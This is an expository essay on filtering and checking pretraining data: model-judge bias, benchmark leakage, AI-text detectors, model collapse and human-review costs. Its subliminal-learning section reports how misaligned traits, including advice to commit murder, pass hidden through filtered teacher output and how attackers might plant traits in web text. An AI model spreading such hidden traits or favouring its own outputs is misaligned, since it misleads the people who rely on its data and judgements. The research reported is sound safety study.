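If all four premises hold, a model judge can apply a standard to far more text than people could read, but its scores can't show that the standard is right.

### Where the standard comes from

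Some filters take their standard of quality from a chain of earlier models. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), Meta trained the classifier it used for Llama 3's pretraining data on scores from Llama 2's chat model. Hugging Face then used Llama 3 to grade pages for FineWeb-Edu, and other developers have reused FineWeb-Edu's grading scale and scores. Outsiders can't inspect either Llama model's training data.

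*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes one such reuse. The researchers graded 50 Romanian web texts by hand and added 50 translated texts from FineWeb-Edu, keeping the scores that its classifier had given them. They used these 100 texts to choose the language model and prompt that would grade a much larger sample. The translated texts gave a more even spread of scores and aligned the Romanian scale with the English one. But a model and prompt whose scores differed from the FineWeb-Edu classifier's were less likely to be chosen, even where the classifier was wrong.

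### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose a grader passes 100 documents, but careful readers would pass only 60 of them. A builder trains a classifier on the grader's decisions. The classifier also passes 100 documents, 90 of which the grader passed, so the builder reports 90% agreement.

If the classifier's errors are unrelated to quality, readers would approve 60% of the 90 shared documents, the same share as of the grader's full 100. That gives 54 approved documents, and the total stays at 54 if the classifier's other ten picks are all bad.

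Other assumptions give different totals with the same 90% agreement:

| Grader's picks that the classifier drops | Picks that it adds | Documents readers would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bad | Ten good | 70 |
| Six good, four bad | Ten bad | 54 |
| Ten good | Ten bad | 50 |

A classifier that copied the grader perfectly would get 60, so one with 90% agreement can be better or worse than a perfect copy. In general, the share of its picks that readers would approve is

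a × g + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the agreement, g is the share of the picks common to the classifier and the grader that readers would approve, and h is the same share for the classifier's other picks. A test against the grader's labels measures only a. To estimate g and h, a builder has to ask people.

*RARE* (2026), a project that builds tests for document search, ran this kind of check on a model that filtered its test material. Eight researchers judged 480 items using the model's rubric. At one stage, they would have kept 51 of the 120 items the model rejected, but would have rejected only 8 of the 120 it passed. The project accepts many false rejections because a flawed test question does more harm than a missing one. A builder short of good training text might prefer to let in more flawed text and lose less good text.

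### Whether a judge can improve on its examples

A judge can be better than its examples, though the second and third premises seem to imply otherwise. A classifier can generalize from trusted examples. One trained on Nordic languages selected useful French text, and Nait Saada and colleagues' classifier picked web pages that trained a better model than its trusted set did. A classifier can also average out a grader's random errors. In the table's first row, for instance, it drops ten documents that the grader passed by mistake.

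Consistent errors, such as Llama's generous grades, remain. The objection shows that a judge may be better than its source, but without evidence beyond the grader's labels, a builder can't tell whether it is, because improvements and new mistakes both count as disagreement with those labels.

Human judgement varies too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked language researchers to compare 400 pairs of model-written answers without knowing which models had written them. The two annotators whose labels they used agreed on only 266 pairs. So the "60 documents that readers would pass" in the example would depend on which readers judged them.

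### When checking is easier than writing

A reader can recognize a good novel without being able to write one. A model might also recognize text that is better than anything it could produce, or better than most of what it learned from. This is most plausible when the page contains the evidence of its quality, such as a paragraph that contradicts the one before it. But a page that gives the wrong date for a battle may contain no clue that the date is wrong.

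A reference text makes such errors easier to catch, but only in claims it covers. In *It's All Training* (2026), a study of models trained entirely on machine-written text, two models answered questions about 600 subjects with detailed Wikipedia articles, and a third model, acting as judge, compared each claim in the answers with the article. Excluding answers in which a model declined to commit itself, the judge could neither confirm nor refute 56% of one model's claims and 47% of the other's. Most web pages would presumably be harder to check, since they don't come with a matching reference article.

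Models can also be inconsistent when comparing two answers. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers to judges from four model families, then swapped the order and asked again. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases, and Google's Gemma 2 did so in 78.8%. Choosing at random would change the winner in 50% of cases, so the order of the answers must have systematically influenced the choice. All four families date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

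### Model judges and familiar writing

Model judges also tend to favour their own writing and that of similar models. This weakens the best defence of the second premise, which is that a capable model has learned a broadly sound standard from all its training data.

The bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may write better ones. Awuni and colleagues found that the obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers, mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. It made Alibaba's Qwen look strongly biased and 01.AI's Yi almost unbiased. They instead compared different judges' support for the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, while Qwen's got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a gap of 7.6 percentage points in both cases.

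Across all four model families, a judge from the same family gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support on average. No model judged its own answers, so this was a preference for answers from related models. The preference did not shrink when the researchers controlled for which answer human annotators preferred.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, a judge assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of answers from related models as to each token of other answers. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect. But if judges do reward predictable text, their grading resembles perplexity filtering, with the judge's undisclosed training data as the trusted set.

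Other studies have found similar preferences. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This included a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested, all of which handle images as well as text.

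*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work that links a model's bias toward its own output to its ability to recognize that output. A model could still recognize its own style when names are hidden.

These experiments mostly compare models' answers with each other, whereas a filter mostly compares web pages. The evidence about filters is mixed. *It's All Training* presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In a sample of 100 English documents per corpus, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave SYNTH an average score of 2.23, compared with 1.64 for a collection of Wikipedia articles and 1.21 for ordinary FineWeb pages. SYNTH consists largely of questions with worked answers, so it may deserve a higher score for teaching value.

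The researchers used this classifier to check scores from propella-1, another model-based annotator, and the two ranked the corpora in the same order. They call the second check independent, but two machine judges can agree because they share a bias, in which case the second adds little evidence.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found no such advantage for machine writing. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, had 35 models write comments on the same videos, and ran both sets through standard filters. Human comments survived about as often as the most varied machine-written ones and more often than the rest. Human and machine comments also had similar educational scores. Several of the filters remove repetition, so they probably removed more of the comments that came from a single model. A preference in head-to-head judging may therefore have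 little effect on what a full pipeline keeps.

### Training small models on each candidate set

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because a builder can test a judge against something other than its labels. Builders usually do this by training the same small model on each candidate dataset and comparing the results. If text that the judge rejected produces the better model, the judge was wrong about which text was useful, however closely it agreed with the grader.

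The test is practical because datasets usually rank in much the same order whether the models trained on them are small or large. Li and colleagues built ten datasets in different ways and trained models of three sizes on each. Scores at 400 million parameters correlated at 0.885 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at 1.4 billion correlated at 0.919. The smallest run took 26 GPU-hours and the largest 3,700, so a builder can test over 100 datasets in the GPU time of one large run.

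The ranking can still change with scale, as it did in the Stanford experiments with unfiltered text. A model can also be too weak to reveal a difference. *It's All Training* compared three models of about 600 million parameters each, pretrained on different data. The one trained on SYNTH averaged 42.2% on multiple-choice tests. The models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs scored 26.1% and 25.1%, close to what guessing would give on four-choice questions, so the comparison can't rank those two datasets against each other.

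SYNTH's lead is also hard to interpret because the corpus includes multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave the other two models extra training on conversations and exam questions so that they could answer in the right format. The gap remained, so the researchers argue that format isn't the whole explanation. But brief extra training may not have the same effect as training on the format throughout, as SYNTH's model did.

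A builder can apply this test to any kind of text, provided there is enough of it. Li and colleagues' smallest run used 8.2 billion tokens. The result applies to the collection as a whole, so it doesn't show which documents are good. It also depends on what the builder measures after training.

### Tracing a document's influence

Influence methods estimate how a single document changes a model's performance on a chosen test. Measuring this exactly would require training one model with the document and another without it, which takes far too much computation to repeat for billions of documents. Influence methods instead use gradients, which list how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly.

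Let g_z be the gradient for training document z and g_q the gradient for test text q. A basic training step on z changes the parameters by −η × g_z, where η is the step size. The loss on q then changes by approximately

−η × (g_q · g_z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, take a model with two parameters, a step size of 0.1, and a test gradient of (1, −1). A document with gradient (2, 1) gives a product of 1, so training on it lowers the test loss by about 0.1. A document with gradient (−1, 3) gives −4, so training on it raises the loss by about 0.4.

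This covers one step at one moment in training. The classical influence function estimates the effect on the finished model by adding a correction for how the rest of the data constrains the parameters:

influence of z on q = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. A negative result means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on q. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so practical methods approximate it. DsDm, the data-selection paper mentioned earlier, uses estimates of this general kind to choose pretraining text for target tasks.

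Computing a gradient for every page in a crawl would take about as much computation as training on the whole crawl. A builder can instead estimate influence for a sample of pages and train a small model to predict it for the rest. The small model is another learned judge, but its training labels are estimated effects on a model rather than opinions about a page, so a builder can test them by retraining with and without groups of documents.

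Influence methods can in principle score any document, including informal or oddly formatted ones that a style-based classifier would reject. They can't establish that a document is true. If the test text contains a common misconception, a page that repeats it will score as helpful. Someone must still choose and vet the test text, but it can be much smaller than the crawl.

### Running code and checking proofs

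Formal checks do not depend on learned judgement or on how closely a text resembles Wikipedia. A builder can run a program and check whether its output is right, or submit a proof to software such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

*It's All Training* used a simple version for arithmetic. It took about 3,000 mathematical problem templates, changed the numbers, and recalculated the solutions symbolically. This gives many new problems with reliable answers. However, a language model still wrote the accompanying text, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound explanation.

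Checking code is more complicated because it requires tests that define what the program should do. Many files on the web have no tests or depend on other files that a crawler didn't collect. If a model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the program will pass. Similarly, a proof checker verifies the theorem as someone formalized it, which may not be the theorem they meant. Most mathematics on the web is in ordinary prose, so someone has to formalize it first.

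Formal checks can therefore verify calculations, testable code and formal proofs, as well as parts of other documents. For example, the program that Dougherty and Horne used on psychology papers recalculates printed statistics, but it can't check whether the experiment happened. Formal checks can't verify most of what appears in news, history, advice and fiction. Even where they establish correctness, a model may learn little from one more correct sum after thousands of others.

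### When benchmarks close the circle

Benchmarks provide outside evidence only if builders don't tune their filters to them. Li and colleagues chose their classifier's trusted set and cut-off by comparing benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to build a useful dataset, but it makes those scores weaker evidence that the filter recognizes quality in general.

In an extreme case, Nait Saada and colleagues compared five trusted sets by training models on the text selected with each one, then testing the models on the science quiz ARC-Easy. The best score came from using ARC-Easy itself as the trusted set. A builder who judged filters by that quiz alone would conclude that 2,250 quiz questions define good writing better than millions of documents.

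A filter can also let test questions into the training data. Godey and colleagues tested this by hiding 35 benchmark items among 99,965 FineWeb documents and ranking all the documents with four quality classifiers. The items came from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The DataComp-LM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them consistently high, but not as high. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, which had learned from broader criteria, did not noticeably favour them. This makes sense, because the DataComp-LM classifier learned from direct answers to questions and FineWeb-Edu's learned from grades for teaching value.

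A filter that keeps only the top 5% of a crawl makes any leaked question it keeps 20 times as common in the training set as in the crawl. At the 10% cut-off that Li and colleagues used, the factor is 10.

Godey and colleagues then searched the training data of two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. They found exact matches for 1% of MMLU questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second generation's, which includes the DataComp-LM dataset. They attribute the rise partly to the change of filter. But the two generations' data differ in other ways, and the search also counted generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

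OLMo 2 and one of Godey and colleagues' own models each scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, and Llama 3.1 scored 8.4 points higher. These gaps don't show how much the leaks helped, because the matched questions may have leaked into all these models' training data or may just have been easier.

The comparison is somewhat cleaner for HellaSwag. Many of its items come from the how-to site WikiHow, and 19% of those had an exact match in OLMo 2's data. A small OLMo 2 model scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items overall, while the other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. If leakage explains the difference, it added less than one point to OLMo 2's score across all the WikiHow items.

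Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that leakage did not produce their results. They searched their filtered dataset for passages containing the last sentence of an MMLU question and one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.8% on MMLU before the removal and 52.7% after. The search flagged only 0.007% of the samples. This is compatible with the 24% figure for OLMo 2 because that figure is a share of questions, not documents, and a few pages can contain many questions.

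The experiment makes it unlikely that exact copies explain the classifier's advantage in that run. It is weaker evidence about longer training, because the model was trained on 276 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 model of similar size was trained on about 5 trillion and would have encountered any leaked question more often. The search could also miss reworded questions. It left in all the pages that merely resemble test questions, and favoring such pages is the other way a filter tuned to benchmarks can raise scores.

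Developers have little reason to be strict about removing test questions from their training data. Godey and colleagues considered doing so but decided against it, because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them.

Their models lagged on benchmarks but did well when a language model judged their writing. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.1% on English and French benchmarks, against 72.2% for Llama 3.1, yet the judge rated its continuations of recent paper abstracts above Llama 3.1's. The judge was Llama 3.3, and Llama 3.1 had labelled the data used to train their filter. A bias toward Llama models can't explain why the judge rated Llama 3.1 lower, but the filter and the judge may favour the same kind of prose.

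A model is less likely to do well by accident on tests that played no part in choosing its training data. The researchers behind SYNTH had added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after evaluations during development revealed gaps, so those evaluations helped shape the corpus. They later collected the 600 Wikipedia subjects mentioned above, none of which were covered by SYNTH's source articles.

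On subjects from the source articles, a SYNTH-trained model declined to answer 20% of the time. When it did answer, 82% of the claims that the judge could settle were correct. On the new subjects, it declined 67% of the time and its accuracy fell to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters, stayed at about 81% accuracy and declined only 7% of the time. Both machine judges had ranked SYNTH first for educational value, but neither score measured how much of the world the corpus covered.

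## Finding and excluding machine-written text

All of SYNTH is known to be machine-written. A web crawl also contains machine-written pages, but few are labeled, so a builder who wants to exclude them needs either a detector or reliable dates.

### How much of the crawl is machine-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots covering January 2021 to July 2026. Open Pangram, a free detector, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of the July 2026 pages. The share was 35% among pages in that snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

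The share also depends on the type of site. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are based on only about 16 and 5 flagged pages. The detector also flagged 0.2 to 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages in 2021 and 2022, when there was little machine writing, so perhaps half of the 2026 flags on these sites are false alarms.

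Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also report 35%, but for a different group of pages. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive by the month they were first archived, from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's 35% covers dated pages from the whole period since November 2022, including the early months when machine text was rarer, so the match is partly a coincidence. Both studies also used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so an error common to its products would affect both.

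### How a detector works

Most detectors are classifiers like those trained on trusted texts, but they learn from examples of human-written and machine-written text. Pew's detector is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from a project called EditLens. According to *MixDetect* (2026), the EditLens data contain human texts, AI-edited versions of them, and fully AI-generated versions. The data have separate parts for training a detector, choosing its threshold, and testing it.

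The detector gives each page a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2, a threshold it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores between 0.16 and 0.63 as a sign of AI editing and only higher ones as a sign of AI generation. Pew's 10% therefore includes pages that people wrote and a model then edited.

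Such a classifier can pick up on word choice. The same study found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. Zero-shot detectors need no labelled examples. Binoculars, for instance, uses existing language models to measure how predictable a text is, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Perplexity filtering, described earlier, favours predictable text, so it may let in more machine writing.

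### Where detectors fail

Short texts give a detector little evidence. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars caught 96.6% of machine texts of 11 to 50 words but flagged 17.9% of human ones. Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but each length band contained only 20 human and 20 machine texts. A detector with a true error rate of 14% would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

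Detectors can also miss text from models unlike those they learned from. Pangram's detector missed text from the two oldest OpenAI models in the tests, which were built to continue a text rather than follow instructions. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested classifiers on text from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released after the classifiers' training data was collected. It concluded that strong benchmark results don't show that a detector will work on new models.

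Detectors can perform much worse outside English. One widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-written, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open detector caught 36.3% of machine-written texts in languages other than English, and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 70.8%.

Light AI editing is hard to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that an EditLens detector flagged 65% of human texts after heavy AI polishing but only 8% after extremely light polishing. A dataset builder may not mind missing the lightly polished texts, because a text in which a model fixed a few commas is still largely a person's work.

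False alarm rates also vary widely between detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran two detectors on 20,100 pages from crawls made before machine text was common. The open detector flagged 1,593 (7.9%), and Pangram 4 flagged two others. The study therefore treats the open detector's flags as errors. That is probably right for nearly all of them, but Pangram 4 could have missed a little early machine text if it is as poor at recognizing the oldest models' output as its predecessor was.

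### Why 96% agreement can be unimpressive

To check its results, the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector as well. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but their Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each detector flagged its usual share of pages at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

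Most of Pew's pages are human-written, so two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most of them whatever their skill. Pew's two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. The detectors therefore closed only about 61% of the gap between 90% and 100%. The following invented counts for 1,000 pages reproduce both figures:

| | Commercial detector flags | Commercial detector passes |
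|---|---|---|
| **Open detector flags** | 34 | 20 |
| **Open detector passes** | 20 | 926 |

In this example, both detectors put the share of machine-written pages at 5.4%, so either could be used to estimate a trend. But each flags 54 pages, 20 of which the other does not flag, so deleting the flagged pages would produce a different training set with each detector.

Kappa can be higher in a balanced sample even when agreement is lower. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older Pangram detector with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Chance agreement was only 50%, so kappa was 0.764. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

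### Dating web pages

A builder with reliable dates could admit old pages without running a detector. But only 10 to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code, so admitting only pages dated before December 2022 would discard at least 85% of the crawl, including most of the old human writing. The dated pages aren't a random subset either. Dates can also be misleading, because a site owner can add new text to an old article without changing its date.

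The date of the crawl is safer evidence, since any text in a 2021 snapshot existed in 2021. The DataComp-LM pool, for example, contains only crawls from before 2023. The drawback is that old crawls, like the old books AI companies are now buying in bulk, contain nothing about later events.

### What a detector leaves behind

For newer crawls, a dataset builder has to rely on a detector and accept its errors. Suppose the detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The 90% is an assumption. The 1% is roughly the share of pages from before ChatGPT that Open Pangram flagged in Pew's samples.

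If 100 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, the filter removes 90 of them and 9 human pages. That leaves 10 machine-written pages among 901, or 1.1%. If 350 of the 1,000 are machine-written, 35 remain among about 679, or 5.2%. In general, the share that remains is

m′ = m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − f))

where m is the machine-written share before filtering, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on d. The lower two rates in this table are those of Pangram 4 and the open detector on languages other than English, again with 1% false alarms.

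| Detection rate | Left if 10% was machine-written | Left if 35% was machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 70.8% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| 36.3% | 6.7% | 25.7% |

Where machine text is rare, human-written pages make up a larger share of what a detector removes. If 1% of .edu pages are machine-written, the 90% detector removes 9 machine-written pages and about 10 human-written ones from every 1,000. A dataset builder might reasonably skip the detector for such sites.

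The machine-written pages that a detector misses probably come disproportionately from new models or from people who edited the output, so running a similar detector a second time would catch few of them.

### Model collapse

How much the remaining machine text matters depends on what it does to a model. The best-known worry is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe as a cycle:

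1. Train a model on human text.
2. Have it generate a new dataset.
3. Train the next model on that dataset.
4. Repeat.

The main cause of collapse is that every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare dialect, and the model generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them is about the dialect is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model's training data won't include the dialect, and no later generation can recover it. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the outputs become nearly uniform.

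Two other errors can speed this up. A model may be too simple to represent the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also miss the best fit, even when the model could represent it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the cycle with OPT-125m, a small Meta model, and a dataset of Wikipedia text. Each generation read passages of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When no original text was kept, the models' performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

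The experiment's conditions are harsher than those on the web. Each model learned from a single predecessor, whereas web pages come from many models and people. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual text even before any retraining.

### Keeping some human data

Builders don't have to discard their old data when new data arrives. Aaron Snoswell, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argues that the prospect of catastrophic collapse may be overstated because in most studies synthetic data replaces human data. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, analyse what happens when synthetic data is gradually added to the original set. They prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without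 some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even when the original data is kept.

A 2026 result seems to require even less. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* announced that adding a single outside data point prevents collapse. The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. A later version appeared in Physical Review Letters.

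Repeated coin flips illustrate the argument. Suppose you flip a coin 100 times, make a new coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads you got, and repeat the process with the new coin. The expected share of heads in each round equals the share in the round before, so nothing corrects random drift. Eventually a round comes out all heads or all tails, and every later round does the same. If the first coin has a 70% chance of heads, the process ends in all heads 70% of the time.

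If every round also includes one flip of the original coin, a run of all heads is no longer permanent, because a real tail will eventually turn up. Jangjoo and colleagues show that this works no matter how many machine-generated flips each round contains, which is surprising because one data point among millions normally makes no difference.

A small amount of real data can prevent permanent collapse, but an accurate model needs much more. When a model of a fair coin gets one real flip per round, Jangjoo and colleagues' long-run formula makes every estimate of the chance of heads between 0 and 100% equally likely, so the model does no better than a random guess. With 10 real flips per round, the estimate is typically within about 11 percentage points of the true 50%, and with 100, within about 4. They also note that large neural networks work in a very different regime from these simple models.

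### Human origin or verified content

Another reply is that a builder should check whether a text is right and ignore who wrote it. SilentRoom Journal's essay *Wittgenstein Knew Why AI Gets Dumber on Synthetic Data* calls the division into human and synthetic text a red herring and argues that what matters is whether a text holds up to scrutiny. The essay reports no experiment, but some evidence in earlier sections is consistent with its argument. People wrote the false news articles that passed GPT-3's filter, and the trusted set that worked best for DataComp-LM was partly machine-written.

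Dolezal and colleagues found little sign that machine text is making the web less accurate. They extracted factual claims from their sampled sites and had 50 people check them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). With only 33 monthly samples, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the same study, sites classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Fact-checking would miss these differences, since every page in such a collection could be accurate while the collection as a whole covered fewer ideas. Verification also can't restore a rare dialect that models no longer write, and it is expensive for most text, which formal checks don't cover.

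Shumailov and colleagues therefore emphasize origin. They argue that developers need continued access to text that models didn't write, and point out that rare content often concerns marginalized groups. But human origin is only a proxy for variety. A million near-identical product descriptions written by people would add little, while a model's transcript of a previously unrecorded speaker could add some. The two sides are largely worried about different harms, since checking content protects a model from errors and fresh outside material keeps its output from becoming less varied.

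### Traits that pass through clean text

Research on subliminal learning gives a separate reason to care about where a text comes from. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the text shows no sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that wasn't a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no comparable effect.

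Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model on insecure computer code, which also made it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They then had the teacher solve school maths problems and discarded every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of misbehaviour that a model judge could find, which removed 56% of its output. A student trained on the remaining solutions, all of which had correct final answers, still gave misaligned answers, such as recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

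The explanation lies in the models' parameters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J lists how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

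Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

Imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher or, in rare cases, neither towards nor away from it. The proof assumes that the two models share a starting point, and it covers only one small training step. A shared starting point also seemed to matter in the experiments, where traits usually failed to pass between different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

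Ordinary prose can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal wrote faithful paraphrases of other texts. Student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points after training on paraphrases of texts unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the preference. This matters to developers who have a model rewrite web pages for training, because a reader would find nothing wrong by comparing each paraphrase with its original.

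It is still unclear how long such traits last and how general the effect is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits down chains of models and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If so, pretraining may be much less exposed, since it adjusts all of a model's parameters.

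The risk is also lower in pretraining on a crawl, because a new model starts from its own random parameters, which differ from those of the models that wrote the pages. The risk is greatest when developers train a model on the output of its own earlier versions. However, Cloud and colleagues suggest that a model might become similar enough to another to pick up its traits by first imitating its behaviour, and they warn that attackers might plant traits in scraped web text.

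A filter that checks only content is poorly suited to this problem. Cloud and colleagues found that a model didn't pick up the preference when they put the number lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. Neither people nor model judges could reliably find the trait in the data. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing the transfer require knowing the trait in advance.

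Even then, banning the tokens that carry a trait may not remove it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told a model that it loved snails and asked it for lists of numbers. When they banned all digits, "snail" made up 1.9% of the list items. When they banned that word, fragments such as "sna" made up 2.6%, and when they banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%. These bans applied while the model was writing, so it could switch to other tokens. A filter that deletes finished documents prevents this switching, but it can still miss signals in the documents it keeps.

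In a test with ravens and snails, the widest ban did cut the trait's transfer to a student by three quarters. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer without a ban, by altering the small part of the teacher's network that writes the trait into its output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Developers can do both with their own synthetic data, but for an unlabelled web page they usually don't know which model to test.

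## How far human checking can scale

A builder who doesn't trust a model's grades can ask people to read a sample of the documents, since a whole crawl is too large for people to read. The sample size needed depends on what the builder wants to prove.

### The cost of reading

The DataComp-LM pool holds 200 billion documents. Reading them all at one minute each would take 3.3 billion hours, or about 1.7 million working years of 2,000 hours. One minute is optimistic, since the average document has 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need almost four minutes to finish it.

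The backlog would also grow, because about 750 million of the addresses in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl were new to the archive. They add more than 6,000 working years of checking. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers that score about 11,000 documents a minute on one GPU. At that speed, 900 GPUs could score the whole pool in two weeks.

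Human checking is much more affordable for samples than for whole datasets. *AI Trainer Salary*, by Mercor, which recruits people for this kind of work, puts average US pay at $31 an hour in early 2026. For experts, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

Rates vary a lot around these figures. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 across all kinds of work. For law, medicine and finance, the platforms' medians run from $24 to $300. Recruiters have advertised up to $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Much of this work is harder than grading a web page, so these rates are only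 a rough guide to what grading would cost.

The table assumes that three people read each document for one minute, so that a majority can settle disagreements.

| Task | Documents | Hours | Cost at $31 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a filter on a small sample | 100 | 5 | $155 | $450 |
| Train a classifier on a modest sample | 100,000 | 5,000 | $155,000 | $450,000 |
| Replace Llama's grades for FineWeb-Edu | 460,000 | 23,000 | $713,000 | $2.1 million |
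| Read the whole pool | 200 billion | 10 billion | $310 billion | $900 billion |

In the Arabic project, AlOtaibi and colleagues tested their filters on 100 pages that people had labelled, and trained an educational classifier on 100,000 pages that a model had graded. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the six grades, was 0.48. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on more than four times as many pages, scored 0.50.

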